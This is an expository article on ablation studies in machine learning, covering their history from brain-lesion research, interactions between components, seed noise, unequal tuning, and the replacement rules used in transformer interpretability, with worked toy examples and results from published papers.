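# Ablation studies: learning what matters by removing parts of a model

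## What is an ablation study, and where did the method come from?

An ablation study is an experiment in which researchers remove or alter one part of a machine-learning system and measure how the system's performance changes. In *Utilizing Large Language Models for Ablation Studies in Machine Learning*, Sheikholeslami, Ghasemirahni and colleagues (2025) describe the purpose as insight into "the individual contribution of different building blocks and components". A component can be almost anything a designer could have left out, such as a layer of a neural network, a column of input data, some of the training examples, or a technique used in training.

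The basic calculation is a subtraction. Write P for whatever measure of performance the researchers have chosen. Then

ablation effect of A = P(full system) − P(system without A)

If a classifier labels 75% of photographs correctly, and 72% without component A, the ablation effect of A is three percentage points. An effect of zero means that the system does equally well without A, and a negative effect means that A was doing harm. (For measures where lower is better, such as an error rate, the signs flip.)

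With several components there are two common ways to organize the runs. In a leave-one-out study, researchers start from the full system and take away one component at a time. In an add-one-in study, they start from a plain baseline and add one component at a time. Suppose a photograph classifier consists of a plain network plus three additions: pretraining on other images, augmentation (training on flipped and cropped copies of each photograph) and higher image resolution. The baseline scores 60% and the full system 75%. The other scores, invented for illustration, are these:

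| Component | Baseline plus this component | Add-one-in effect | Full system without it | Leave-one-out effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 70% | 10 points | 74% | 1 point |
| Augmentation | 70% | 10 points | 74% | 1 point |
| Higher resolution | 61% | 1 point | 72% | 3 points |

Both sets of numbers are correct, but they rank the components in opposite orders. Pretraining and augmentation provide much the same benefit here, so each helps a lot without the other and hardly at all with it. Higher resolution helps only once the network is already good. The three additions together gained 15 points, but the add-one-in effects sum to 21 and the leave-one-out effects to 5 because the components interact. A team that looked only at the leave-one-out column might remove both pretraining and augmentation as nearly useless and be left with a 61% classifier.

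### Lesions in brains

The method is much older than computers. In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens cut out parts of the brains of pigeons and other animals and watched what they could no longer do. Birds without a cerebellum could still move but lacked the coordination to walk or fly properly. Birds without cerebral hemispheres flew if thrown into the air but did not set off on their own.

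Physicians studying the human brain had to rely on damage from illness and injury. In 1861 Paul Broca examined a patient named Leborgne, who for years had been able to say little except the syllable "tan", though he seemed to understand what people said. After Leborgne died, Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe and argued that speech production depended on this region.

One deficit after one injury is weaker evidence than it looks. Perhaps speaking is simply harder than understanding, and any sufficiently bad injury would disrupt the harder task first. To rule this out, neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation: damage at place X impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage at place Y impairs task 2 but not task 1. Carl Wernicke supplied the textbook counterpart to Broca's case in the 1870s, with patients who had damage further back in the left hemisphere. They spoke fluently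 but had trouble understanding. (Real patients are messier than the textbook pair.)

Suppose both tasks drew on a single resource and task 1 needed more of it. Damage that slightly reduced the resource would impair task 1 and spare task 2, which is the single deficit, but no amount of damage could impair task 2 and spare task 1. If both patterns occur, the two tasks must depend on at least partly different things. The same argument applies to artificial networks. If deleting one layer ruins a model's arithmetic and leaves its grammar intact, arithmetic may just be the more fragile skill. That explanation becomes much less plausible if deleting a second layer ruins the model's grammar and leaves its arithmetic intact.

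### From brains to programs

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, introduced the word "ablation" to the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech-understanding systems, published in 1975. Newell's problem was that engineers knew how they had built each part of such a system, but not how much each part contributed to its overall performance.

Newell's method requires the system to degrade gracefully, meaning that it must keep working to some extent when a part is missing. If every removal reduces performance to zero, every component has the same ablation effect, equal to the full system's score, and the study cannot distinguish a crucial component from a minor one whose removal crashes the program.

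*Machine Learning as an Experimental Science* (Langley, 1988), an editorial for the journal *Machine Learning*, proposed studying a learning program through "lesions", which meant running it with and without a given component and measuring the difference. A footnote made the comparison with brain research explicit by referring to neuroscientists who remove a well-defined area of the brain. Langley added that researchers can safely omit a component that does not aid learning. As the photograph example shows, that rule is only safe for one component at a time, but Langley also recommended "factorial" designs, which test every combination of settings. For three components, a factorial design needs eight runs and a leave-one-out study needs four.

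Langley also wanted any score to be compared with reference points. If 90% of examples belong to one category, a program that always guesses that category gets 90%, and a learner that reaches 91% has achieved very little. If 30% of the labels in the data are wrong, 69% accuracy is close to the best possible. An ablation effect of one point could be trivial or substantial depending on these bounds.

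Langley argued in the editorial that machine learning could usually do without repeated runs and statistical tests because experimenters controlled everything, with the order of training examples as one exception. That no longer holds for modern neural networks, which start from random weights and usually see their data in random order, so two runs of the same system give different scores. A small ablation effect means little until someone has checked how much scores vary between runs.

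Paul Cohen and Adele Howe, at the University of Massachusetts, argued in the same year that AI researchers built too many systems and evaluated too few. Their group had written a program for mechanical design tasks, such as designing pulley systems and heat sinks. The group ran 125 experiments on different configurations of the program, selectively ablating components. They saw no other way to find out how interactions between components affected the designs.

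They gave two further pieces of advice that still hold up. The first was to look beyond whether removing a component has *some* effect, which takes little insight to predict. A program without its cache (a store of earlier results) will presumably get slower, so the useful question is whether it slows down equally on all types of problem and, if not, why. The second was to replace a component with a cruder one, instead of deleting it, when a program is too brittle to meet Newell's condition. For example, a clever search strategy can be replaced with one that just tries everything. The program still runs, and the difference in performance measures how much the clever strategy contributed.

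### Retraining and switching off

Langley proposed having the program learn again without the component. Researchers now also call a different procedure "ablation", and they use it to answer a different question.

A retraining ablation tests whether a model trained without a component can do as well as one trained with it. *Designing a Performant Ablation Study Framework for PyTorch* (Molinari, 2020), a master's thesis about a software tool for such studies, defines ablation as removing components from a network's architecture or its training dataset. Each new configuration requires editing the code and retraining the model from scratch, which Molinari gives as the reason researchers do not run ablation studies more often. The thesis also distinguishes ablation, which tries out versions of a network to understand what causes its performance, from automated architecture search, which tries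 out many versions to find the best one.

A switch-off ablation tests whether a particular trained network uses the component. Researchers leave the learned weights unchanged and replace the component's output while the network runs. This is what "ablation" usually means in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* describes it as "simulating model inference with the component disabled", where inference means running the trained model.

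A very small model is enough to show that the answers can differ. Let the task be to output a number x, which is either 1 or −1, and give the model two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are both exact copies of x. The model computes

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and learns the weights w₁ and w₂ by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. If both weights start at zero, they receive identical nudges, stay equal, and settle at ½ each. The output is then exactly x and the error is zero.

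The first input can be ablated in two ways, and both give valid results. Setting x₁ to zero in the trained model leaves an output of x/2, so the squared error rises from 0 to ¼, which shows that the model uses x₁. Retraining without x₁ gives w₂ = 1, and the error is zero again. By this second test x₁ contributes nothing, since x₂ carries the same information and the model can learn to rely on it fully.

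The disagreement can also go the other way. Dropout is a training technique that randomly disables some of a network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends, so the finished network has no dropout to remove, but a network trained without it may well perform worse on new data. It therefore makes sense to retrain when deciding what to put into the next system, and to switch parts off when working out how an existing one operates.

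### The parts of a transformer

Most of the recent switch-off studies concern transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each token, called the residual stream. Each unit in the network computes a result from the current vector and adds it back, so the vector is a running sum.

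Two kinds of unit do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each token it assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. An MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, an older and simpler type of network) works on each position separately and transforms what is already there. Ignoring some rescaling steps, the final vector at any position is

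initial token vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

This structure makes switch-off ablation easy to carry out, because a researcher can replace one term of the sum. Choosing the replacement is harder. The change may also alter what later units compute, since every later unit takes the altered stream as input.

At the end, the model turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "Paris" has a logit of 12 and "Rome" a logit of 10, "Paris" gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of "Rome". If switching off one attention head shrinks that gap from 2 to 1, the ratio falls to about 2.7. The head's ablation effect, measured by the change in logit difference,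 is 1.

### Choosing what to remove

An ablation study provides evidence only about the components researchers choose to test, and they often leave out something that other experts consider important. For *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) collected the reviews of about 22,800 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, between 2023 and 2025. They used a language model to sort the reviews and found 5,960 papers, or about 26%, for which a reviewer had asked for a specific missing ablation. The requests were mostly reasonable. In a sample of 50 papers, the authors had accepted the suggestion and added the experiment in 41.

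*ABGEN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can design an ablation experiment once someone has named the component to ablate, which is the easier half of planning one. It used 1,500 test cases built from 807 papers on language processing. In each case, a model received a summary of the research and the name of one component, and wrote a plan for ablating it. Experts rated the plans from 1 to 5 for importance, consistency with the research described, and soundness. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11, while plans by human experts averaged 4.80 on a smaller sample of 20 cases. Some of the failed plans ablated only part of the named component, and others contradicted the setup of the original experiment.

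Expert comments of at most 50 words helped GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, revise its failed plans, raising their average soundness from 2.0 to 4.6. Automatic grading did not work, because a language model used as a judge gave nearly identical scores to the human plans and the best models' plans, while experts saw a gap between them.

Abramovich and Chechik tested how well language models do the harder part of an ablation study, choosing which components to ablate. In one task, models read 83 papers up to the end of the method section and proposed five ablations for each. A panel of three language models compared these proposals with the 230 ablations that the authors had run. Matching two descriptions is a narrower task than grading quality, and the panel agreed moderately well with human annotators. In the other task, models read complete ICLR submissions and proposed two missing ablations for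 each, for comparison with the reviewers' requests. In updated results that include models from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, did best. It found 52% of the authors' ablations and 37% of the reviewers', an average of 45%.

Ten PhD students each tried the first task on one paper. They scored 0.66 on F1, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.43. F1 combines the share of real ablations found with the share of proposals that were correct. The students seem to have done better mostly because they were more selective, since their proposals were correct 1.8 times as often. The models were better at spotting parts to delete than at thinking of informative substitutes, which Cohen and Howe had recommended for testing brittle programs. When the models did suggest a modification, it was often just a different value for a numerical setting.

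These tests score a model against ablations that people thought of, so it would get no credit for an important one that everyone had overlooked. This doesn't appear to explain much of the gap. Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 proposals by GPT-5.4 and found that 58 matched the original authors' ablations, while only 7 of the other 47 were valuable additions.

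## How much did each ingredient of training contribute?

In the photograph example, pretraining and augmentation were worth ten points each on their own but only one point each in the full system. Researchers can put a number on this kind of overlap by training four versions of a system. Write M11 for the score with both components, M10 and M01 for the scores with only one of them, and M00 for the score with neither. Then

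interaction = M11 − M10 − M01 + M00

This is the gain from adding both components together, minus the gains from adding each one alone. If it is zero, the separate effects simply add up. Two invented cases give large interactions of opposite sign:

| | Both parts | Either part alone | Neither | Cost of removing one | Cost of removing both | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
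| Redundant parts | 90 | 89 | 60 | 1 | 30 | −28 |
| Mutually dependent parts | 90 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | +30 |

In a leave-one-out study, both redundant parts would look nearly useless, while the dependent parts would appear to contribute 30 points each, a total of 60 points for a 30-point improvement. An add-one-in study has the opposite errors, since each redundant part would appear to contribute 29 points and each dependent part nothing. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) warns students about the dependent case. If a method helps only when two conditions coincide, varying one condition at a time from ordinary defaults will miss the benefit.

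People who want a single number for each part often use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced to game theory in 1953. It averages the part's contribution over all orders of adding the parts. In a system with two redundant parts, a part might add 29 points if it goes in first and 1 point if it goes in second, for an average of 15. In a system whose two parts depend on each other, a part might add nothing if it goes in first and 30 points if it goes in second, which also averages 15. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it hides the fact that removing one part lowers the score by 1 point in the first system and 30 in the second, which is what an engineer deciding what to cut most needs to know.

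Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, study how to pay contestants who build on each other's work. They show that when parts interact only in pairs, a part's Shapley value is its gain on its own plus half of each of its interactions (here 29 − 14 and 0 + 15). But in a contest for computer-checked proofs, they deleted an earlier solver's work from later proofs in 24 cases, and none of the resulting proofs passed the checker. Without a working version, there is no score to put into the formula, which is Newell's point about graceful degradation again.

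### Correlated inputs

Input features that carry similar information behave like redundant parts, as the two copies of x did under retraining. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area, number of rooms and distance to the nearest station. Large houses have more rooms, so floor area and room count may both have an ablation effect near zero, even if size matters more to the price than anything else. A near-zero effect only means that the model can predict about as well without that feature when it still has the others.

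The usual remedy is to remove related features together, as one component. Using the weights of a fitted regression to measure importance doesn't avoid the problem, because highly correlated predictors make the estimated coefficients less certain, as Krishnamachari notes.

Features can also depend on each other. Calculating the length of a phone call, for example, requires both its start time and its end time. If the prediction depends only on the length, removing either time lowers performance as much as removing both.

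### Reverting several improvements at once

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for interactions among the improvements behind modern language models. Earlier statistical work had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the researchers wanted to know which changes were responsible.

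They express each effect as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. If an old method needs computation C to reach some target and a new method needs C/2, the gain is 2×. Independent gains multiply, so improvements of 2× and 3× should give 6× together.

The experiments used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters (learned numbers), which is tiny by current standards. The group swapped one component at a time for an alternative and retrained the model. For each version, they retuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) by trying at least three values. They then compared how much computation each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest value that every version could reach. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

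| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- |
| Rescaling the vector before each unit instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the optimizer | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the nonlinear function in MLP blocks | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization as the rescaling rule | 1.09× |
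| Choice of schedule for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05× |

They next reverted the nonlinear function, the normalization, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule together, which roughly gives a 2017 transformer. Multiplying their individual effects predicts that the modern version should be 3.55× as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33×.

The size of the discrepancy depends on how the gain is measured. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted across models of many sizes, while a footnote gives 2.7× for a comparison of individual training curves. Since the single effects were not estimated from fits across model sizes, 2.7× is arguably the fairer figure to compare with 3.55×. The combined gain still falls short of the prediction, but by much less.

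The group made the same comparison for the whole step from LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling before transformers and process text one token at a time. The measured gain was 7.9×, while the predicted gain was 21.7×. This adds little independent support, because the prediction multiplies the same single effects by the gain from the LSTM to the early transformer and is too high by almost the same factor, about 2.7.

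Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with an analogy. A Ford Model T engine may perform far worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the parts around it don't fit. Judging the engine by this test would overestimate its contribution to the car's progress, and the same is true of every other part. As in the mutually dependent case above, but to a lesser degree, the drops in performance from removing each part alone add up to more than the drop from removing them all together.

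### Gains that grow with scale

A compute-equivalent gain measured on a small model may not hold for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a gain of 7.9× at a target loss of 5.3 and 29× at a target loss of 4.4.

The reason is that the two architectures improve at different rates. Within the tested range, the loss of each follows

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

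where C is the computation spent on training, 1.9 is an estimate of the unpredictability of the text itself, and A and α are fitted numbers. The exponent α is 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's loss therefore falls faster, and with these exponents its advantage roughly doubles each time computation grows tenfold. No single number describes the gain.

The modern and 2017-style transformers have nearly equal exponents, 0.093 and 0.089. The gap between the two models stays about the same size as computation grows, at least in the tested range, so small ablations give a fair estimate of the effect of that group of changes.

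Extending the curves to the computation available in 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360× since the LSTM. Measured logarithmically, 88% of this gain comes from the move to transformers and a better division of computation between model size and amount of data, two changes whose benefit grows with scale. This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. Widening or narrowing the gap between the exponents by a quarter, while keeping the curves fixed at the lower end of the tested range, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. The measured rise from 7.9× to 29× is much firmer evidence than the projected total.

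The measured efficiency gain also depends on the baseline. A series of increasingly large transformers of one fixed design appears to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but its gain over plain transformers stays constant at 2×.

A component may look useless or harmful in a small model but improve a large one. A team that screens ideas by running ablations on small models will discard it.

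### Removing training data

Gundlach and colleagues did not ablate the training data, partly because loss depends on the text used to measure it. Developers choosing training data usually compare scores on question-answering tests instead. They use small models because each candidate dataset requires a new training run.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) checked how well that practice works. They trained models on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. A seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data. Some of the collections were ablations of Dolma, a large public corpus, with either the computer code, the code and mathematics, the Reddit posts or the Flan instruction data removed. Others differed in how strictly the builders had filtered web pages.

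All models of a given size were trained on the same number of tokens, so removing Reddit meant training on more text from the other sources. The ablation effect of a data source in such a study is therefore its value relative to the text that replaces it.

The test was whether the better of two training data collections at small scale was still better at 1 billion parameters, averaged over ten sets of multiple-choice questions. Rankings at 150 million parameters picked the right winner in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs of 25 collections, leaving about 60 pairs wrong. A 150-million-parameter run uses only about 2% as much computation as the large one, so small runs are a good way to screen collections, but they are weaker evidence for a claim about any one ablated source.

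Some of the errors came from crossovers, in which one collection leads at small scale and another overtakes it at larger scale. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the curves cross but found it hard to tell true crossovers from noise. Eight methods extrapolated trends over several sizes, which could in principle predict a crossover, but for the same compute they did no better than ranking the collections at one size.

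How well small models predicted the ranking depended heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, they predicted it with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation, while rankings on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ stayed close to unpredictable. Accuracy on two programming tests was almost useless at small scale because the small models failed nearly every problem. When the researchers instead measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, they predicted about 80% of the large-scale comparisons. An ablation may therefore show no effect just because the task is too hard for the model.

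### Testing combinations

Langley's factorial designs test every combination of settings, so they measure all the interactions between components. The number of versions doubles with each added component, so four components need 16 versions and ten need 1,024. A fractional factorial design tests only a carefully chosen subset of them.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, tested 8 of the 16 possible combinations of four aids for an AI coding agent. The agent used the same underlying model throughout, with no retraining, to write input files for GEOS, a simulator of underground rock and fluids. The aids were retrieval (searching the documentation by meaning), a stop check that prevents the agent from finishing with an invalid file, a validator that the agent can call while working, and a memory sheet of common terms.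 Each score is an average of three runs and measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the agent's files are to a correct set.

| Aids switched on | Score | Retrieval and stop check in the same state? | Validator and memory in the same state? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.910 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieval, memory | 0.885 | No | No |
| Stop check, memory | 0.919 | No | No |
| Retrieval, stop check | 0.857 | Yes | Yes |
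| Validator, memory | 0.921 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieval, validator | 0.893 | No | No |
| Stop check, validator | 0.917 | No | No |
| All four | 0.885 | Yes | Yes |

The main effect of an aid is the average score of the four versions that have it minus the average of the four that lack it. Retrieval's main effect is −0.037, so it made the agent worse on these tasks. The other three effects are all within 0.011 of zero. Each estimate uses all eight scores, comparing four versions with four, whereas a leave-one-out study would compare one version with one.

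The eight versions also balance out the pairwise interactions, so these do not distort the main effects. But the design cannot show which pair is interacting. To estimate the interaction of retrieval and the stop check, one compares the versions with both on or both off, which average 0.893, with the versions with only one on, which average 0.904. The last two columns of the table are identical, so the same comparison also estimates the interaction of the validator and memory, and no analysis of these eight scores can separate the two. The columns match because every version has an even number of aids switched on. Each main effect is also mixed with the three-way interaction of the other aids, which experimenters usually assume to be small.

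Even a full design would measure effects only on the tasks it used. On GEOS, the stop check had a main effect of −0.008. On a different simulator, OpenFOAM, Ho and colleagues found that it raised scores by 0.168, far more than any other aid, because agents there tended to leave out required files. They ran each version only once on OpenFOAM.

### Noise between runs

For some of the collections in *DataDecide*, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points on most tests, even at 1 billion parameters. Krishnamachari's rule of thumb is that detecting a true difference of Δ between two versions four times out of five takes about 8 × (s/Δ)² seeds, where s is the standard deviation of the measured difference from seed to seed. If s is 2 points and Δ is 1 point, each version needs 32 seeds.

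Zanolini and Le showed that a comparison using one seed can favor a change that does nothing. They renamed one variable in a program that trains a small language model, which left the computation unchanged, and compared single runs of the two versions 20 times. The renamed version did better 8 times.

Interactions are even harder to measure because each one combines four noisy averages. If single runs have standard deviation σ and each of the four versions gets m runs, the standard error of the interaction is 2σ/√m. For an effect of the same size, an interaction needs four times as many runs in total as a simple comparison of two versions. Zanolini and Le used their measured noise to calculate that an estimated interaction of 1% of the baseline score would need 33 runs per version, or 132 in total, to differ from zero at the usual 95% level. With that many runs, a true interaction of exactly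 that size would be detected only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 270 runs in total.

They then ran a test with 40 runs, ten for each version, on two changes: halving the batch (the amount of data per training step) and halving the network's depth setting. They predicted in writing that the interaction would be clearly positive. On their own, the changes had clear effects of 0.097 and 0.374 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. The interaction was 0.071, with a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.155, which includes zero, so the prediction failed. One reason was that the formula assumes equal noise across versions, but the standard deviation was 0.011 for the original recipe and 0.112 with both changes. These were five-minute training runs, and longer ones may well be less noisy, but few published ablations use close to 40 runs per pair.

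### Unequal tuning

More seeds do not help if one version has better settings than the other. Researchers typically tune the learning rate and similar settings for the full system, then remove a component and retrain with the same settings. Part of the resulting drop may come from settings that no longer suit the system. The comparison can also be biased when researchers tune a new method for weeks but take the baseline's settings from an old paper.

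By 2017, researchers had published a series of new language-model architectures, each with better scores than the last. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retested several of them with large-scale automatic tuning for every model and found that standard LSTMs outperformed the newer designs. Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, independently set new records on two standard datasets with a plain LSTM and better training techniques. In their 2018 essay *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt described the general problem as a failure to identify the sources of empirical gains, with architecture changes getting credit that belonged to tuning.

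Gundlach and colleagues retuned the learning rate for every ablation, which removes some of the bias. They concede that better settings might still shrink the gaps they measured. For instance, researchers long thought plain gradient descent was inherently worse than Adam for transformers, until more careful tuning brought their performance close together.

The right settings also depend on the data. The 2017 LSTM recipe of Melis and colleagues relied on dropout, which helps prevent a model from memorizing a small dataset. When Gundlach and colleagues trained an LSTM on a large sample of web text, tuning the learning rate separately with and without that dropout, the loss was 6.5 with it and 5.9 without it. If they had kept the 2017 settings, they would have weakened the LSTM baseline and wrongly attributed the difference to the transformer.

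## What should stand in for a part that is switched off?

In a switch-off ablation, the later units keep the weights they learned while the component was running. They will compute with whatever value replaces the component's output, so the researcher has to choose one.

Setting a unit's output to zero in a transformer removes its term from the residual stream, which is equivalent to deleting the unit (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*). However, zero may be far outside the range of outputs that occurred in training. If a component's output always lies between 10 and 12, for example, later units have weights that suit a value near 11. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) argues against using zero because later units may rely on a component's average output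 as a fixed offset.

### Five replacement rules

Write A(x) for the component's output on input x, M(x) for the model's output, and M(x; a) for the model's output when a researcher sets the component to a and lets everything else run as usual. The ablation effect is then

Δ = average over x of L(M(x; a), M(x))

where the loss L measures how far the ablated model's output is from the full model's. The full model has no loss against itself, so there is nothing to subtract. Below, X′ is an input picked at random, independently of x.

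| Rule | Replacement for A(x) | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | Zero, whatever the input |
| Mean | average of A(X′) | The component's average output over a reference set of inputs |
| Resample | A(X′) | Its output on some other input |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) | Its output on π(x), a copy of x altered to remove the detail under study |
| Optimal | the constant a* that minimizes Δ | The one fixed value that does least harm |

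Two toy cases show how much the choice can matter. Both use squared error for L.

In the first case, the component outputs 10 or 12 equally often, and the model adds this number to the rest of its result. Zero ablation is off by 10 half the time and by 12 the other half, so its average squared error is (100 + 144)/2 = 122. Mean ablation substitutes 11, which is always off by 1, so its average squared error is 1. A resampled value is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, which gives an average squared error of (0 + 4)/2 = 2. Optimal ablation has the same error as mean ablation, because no constant does better than 11.

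In the second case the component outputs −1 or +1 equally often, and the model returns five times its square, so the full model always outputs 5. Zero and mean ablation both insert 0, which changes the output to 0 and gives a squared error of 25. Resampling inserts −1 or +1, and optimal ablation can use either value, so both leave the output at 5 and cause no error.

| Rule | 10 or 12, added | −1 or +1, squared |
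| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 122 | 25 |
| Mean | 1 | 25 |
| Resample | 2 | 0 |
| Counterfactual that always swaps the two values | 4 | 0 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0 |

Squaring the component's value removes its sign, so the component carries no information that the output uses. Mean ablation still makes the component look important because it replaces that value with the average of the component's two usual values, which the component never produces.

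### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson, who introduced optimal ablation in 2024, distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the current input. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one. The false information can also contradict what the remaining components carry, producing a combination that never occurred in training and that may make later activations incoherent.

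When the component outputs 10 or 12, deletion contributes 1 point to the effect, because the best guess without knowing which value occurred is 11, which is off by 1. Spoofing accounts for the other 121 points of the zero-ablation effect and for the extra point from resampling. In the squaring example, deletion contributes nothing and spoofing accounts for all 25 points.

Li and Janson prove that no replacement that is independent of the input does less harm than the optimal constant, a*. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component is fixed at a. Any rule that doesn't depend on the current input draws a from some distribution (zero and mean ablation draw the same value every time), so the loss it produces is an average of g(a) over that distribution. This average cannot be lower than g(a*), the smallest value of g. Since a* also contains no information about the input, any harm a rule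 does beyond the optimal effect must be spoofing. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement varies with the input x.

### The rules compared in GPT-2 small

To measure the difference in practice, Li and Janson used a task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In this task, called indirect object identification, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For the counterfactual version, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name repeats,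 so the sentence doesn't indicate which name should come next.

Li and Janson ablated the heads and MLP blocks one at a time. For the median component, the optimal-ablation effect was 11.1% of the zero-ablation effect, 33.0% of the mean-ablation effect and 17.7% of the resample-ablation effect. By the argument above, the remainder is spoofing, so spoofing made up about two-thirds or more of the mean-ablation effect for at least half of the components.

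The rules also ranked the components differently. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation. This is weaker evidence than the ratios, because nobody has established that the counterfactual ranking is the true one. Still, optimal and counterfactual ablation mostly agree on which components matter, even though they are quite different rules.

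Optimal ablation has no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. If the search stops short of the best constant, the measured effect is too large. Each component and each task needs its own search, which rules out methods that test thousands of candidate circuits one after another. Some spoofing can also remain, because every value the component could take may give later units false information.

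### Choosing a rule

Zero ablation needs no reference data, and it is the right test for an engineer who wants to delete the unit without replacing it. For other purposes, it is often too destructive. García-Carrasco and colleagues pruned GPT-2 small down to the parts it needs to predict the last letter of a three-letter acronym. With mean ablation, they could remove all but two attention heads, keeping the MLP blocks, and still get 100% accuracy on their validation set. This made the model 33% smaller, not counting the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once they cut more than about 20%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero ablation for its main experiments, but describes zero as an arbitrary value and repeats the experiments with mean ablation as a check.

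Mean ablation takes little compute and usually keeps the model closer to normal operation, though the squaring example shows that it can fail. It removes information that varies across the reference set and keeps whatever is constant. After mean ablation, a head that outputs a name still indicates that some name comes next, but not which one. Wang and colleagues averaged over the sentences with three different names. Had they averaged over the original sentences, in which one name always occurs twice, the ablated heads would still have carried the information that a name is repeated, which helps to solve the task.

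The replacement rule therefore partly determines what a researcher is explaining. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recommend zero ablation to researchers who want to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and mean ablation to those who take that decision for granted. They also describe a tiny transformer built by hand to compute what fraction of the preceding characters are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. This connection counts as essential under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but as irrelevant under resampling, which leaves it intact.

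Resample ablation gets the squaring example right because it inserts only values that the component produces. Its weakness is that each value comes from a different input. If one head carries "Tom" while the rest of the network is processing a sentence about Mary and John, the later units receive contradictory information.

Counterfactual ablation reduces such contradictions by changing only one detail of the input. But someone has to construct the altered inputs by hand for each task, and there may be no suitable ones for broad behaviors. The replacement can also point to a specific wrong answer, as in the toy case where swapping 10 and 12 causes a drop of 4. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a large gap between counterfactual and mean replacements in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. Ablating the 0.1% of neurons that contributed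 most to language tasks lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 percentage points with counterfactual replacements and by 6.2 with mean replacements. The paper describes the counterfactual values as "actively misleading". Accuracy on other kinds of tasks fell by less than one point with either method, so both support the finding that these neurons mainly serve language, though they give different estimates of how much the neurons contribute.

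### Ablating everything else

A circuit is a group of components proposed as the mechanism behind a behavior. To test whether a circuit is enough to produce the behavior, researchers ablate everything outside it rather than the circuit itself.

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect object identification. In outline, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. When they mean-ablated the other heads, the average logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. They left all the MLP blocks running, so the test shows only that these heads suffice when the MLP blocks are intact.

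Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a version of the score that also allows for how well the model does with nothing left:

faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

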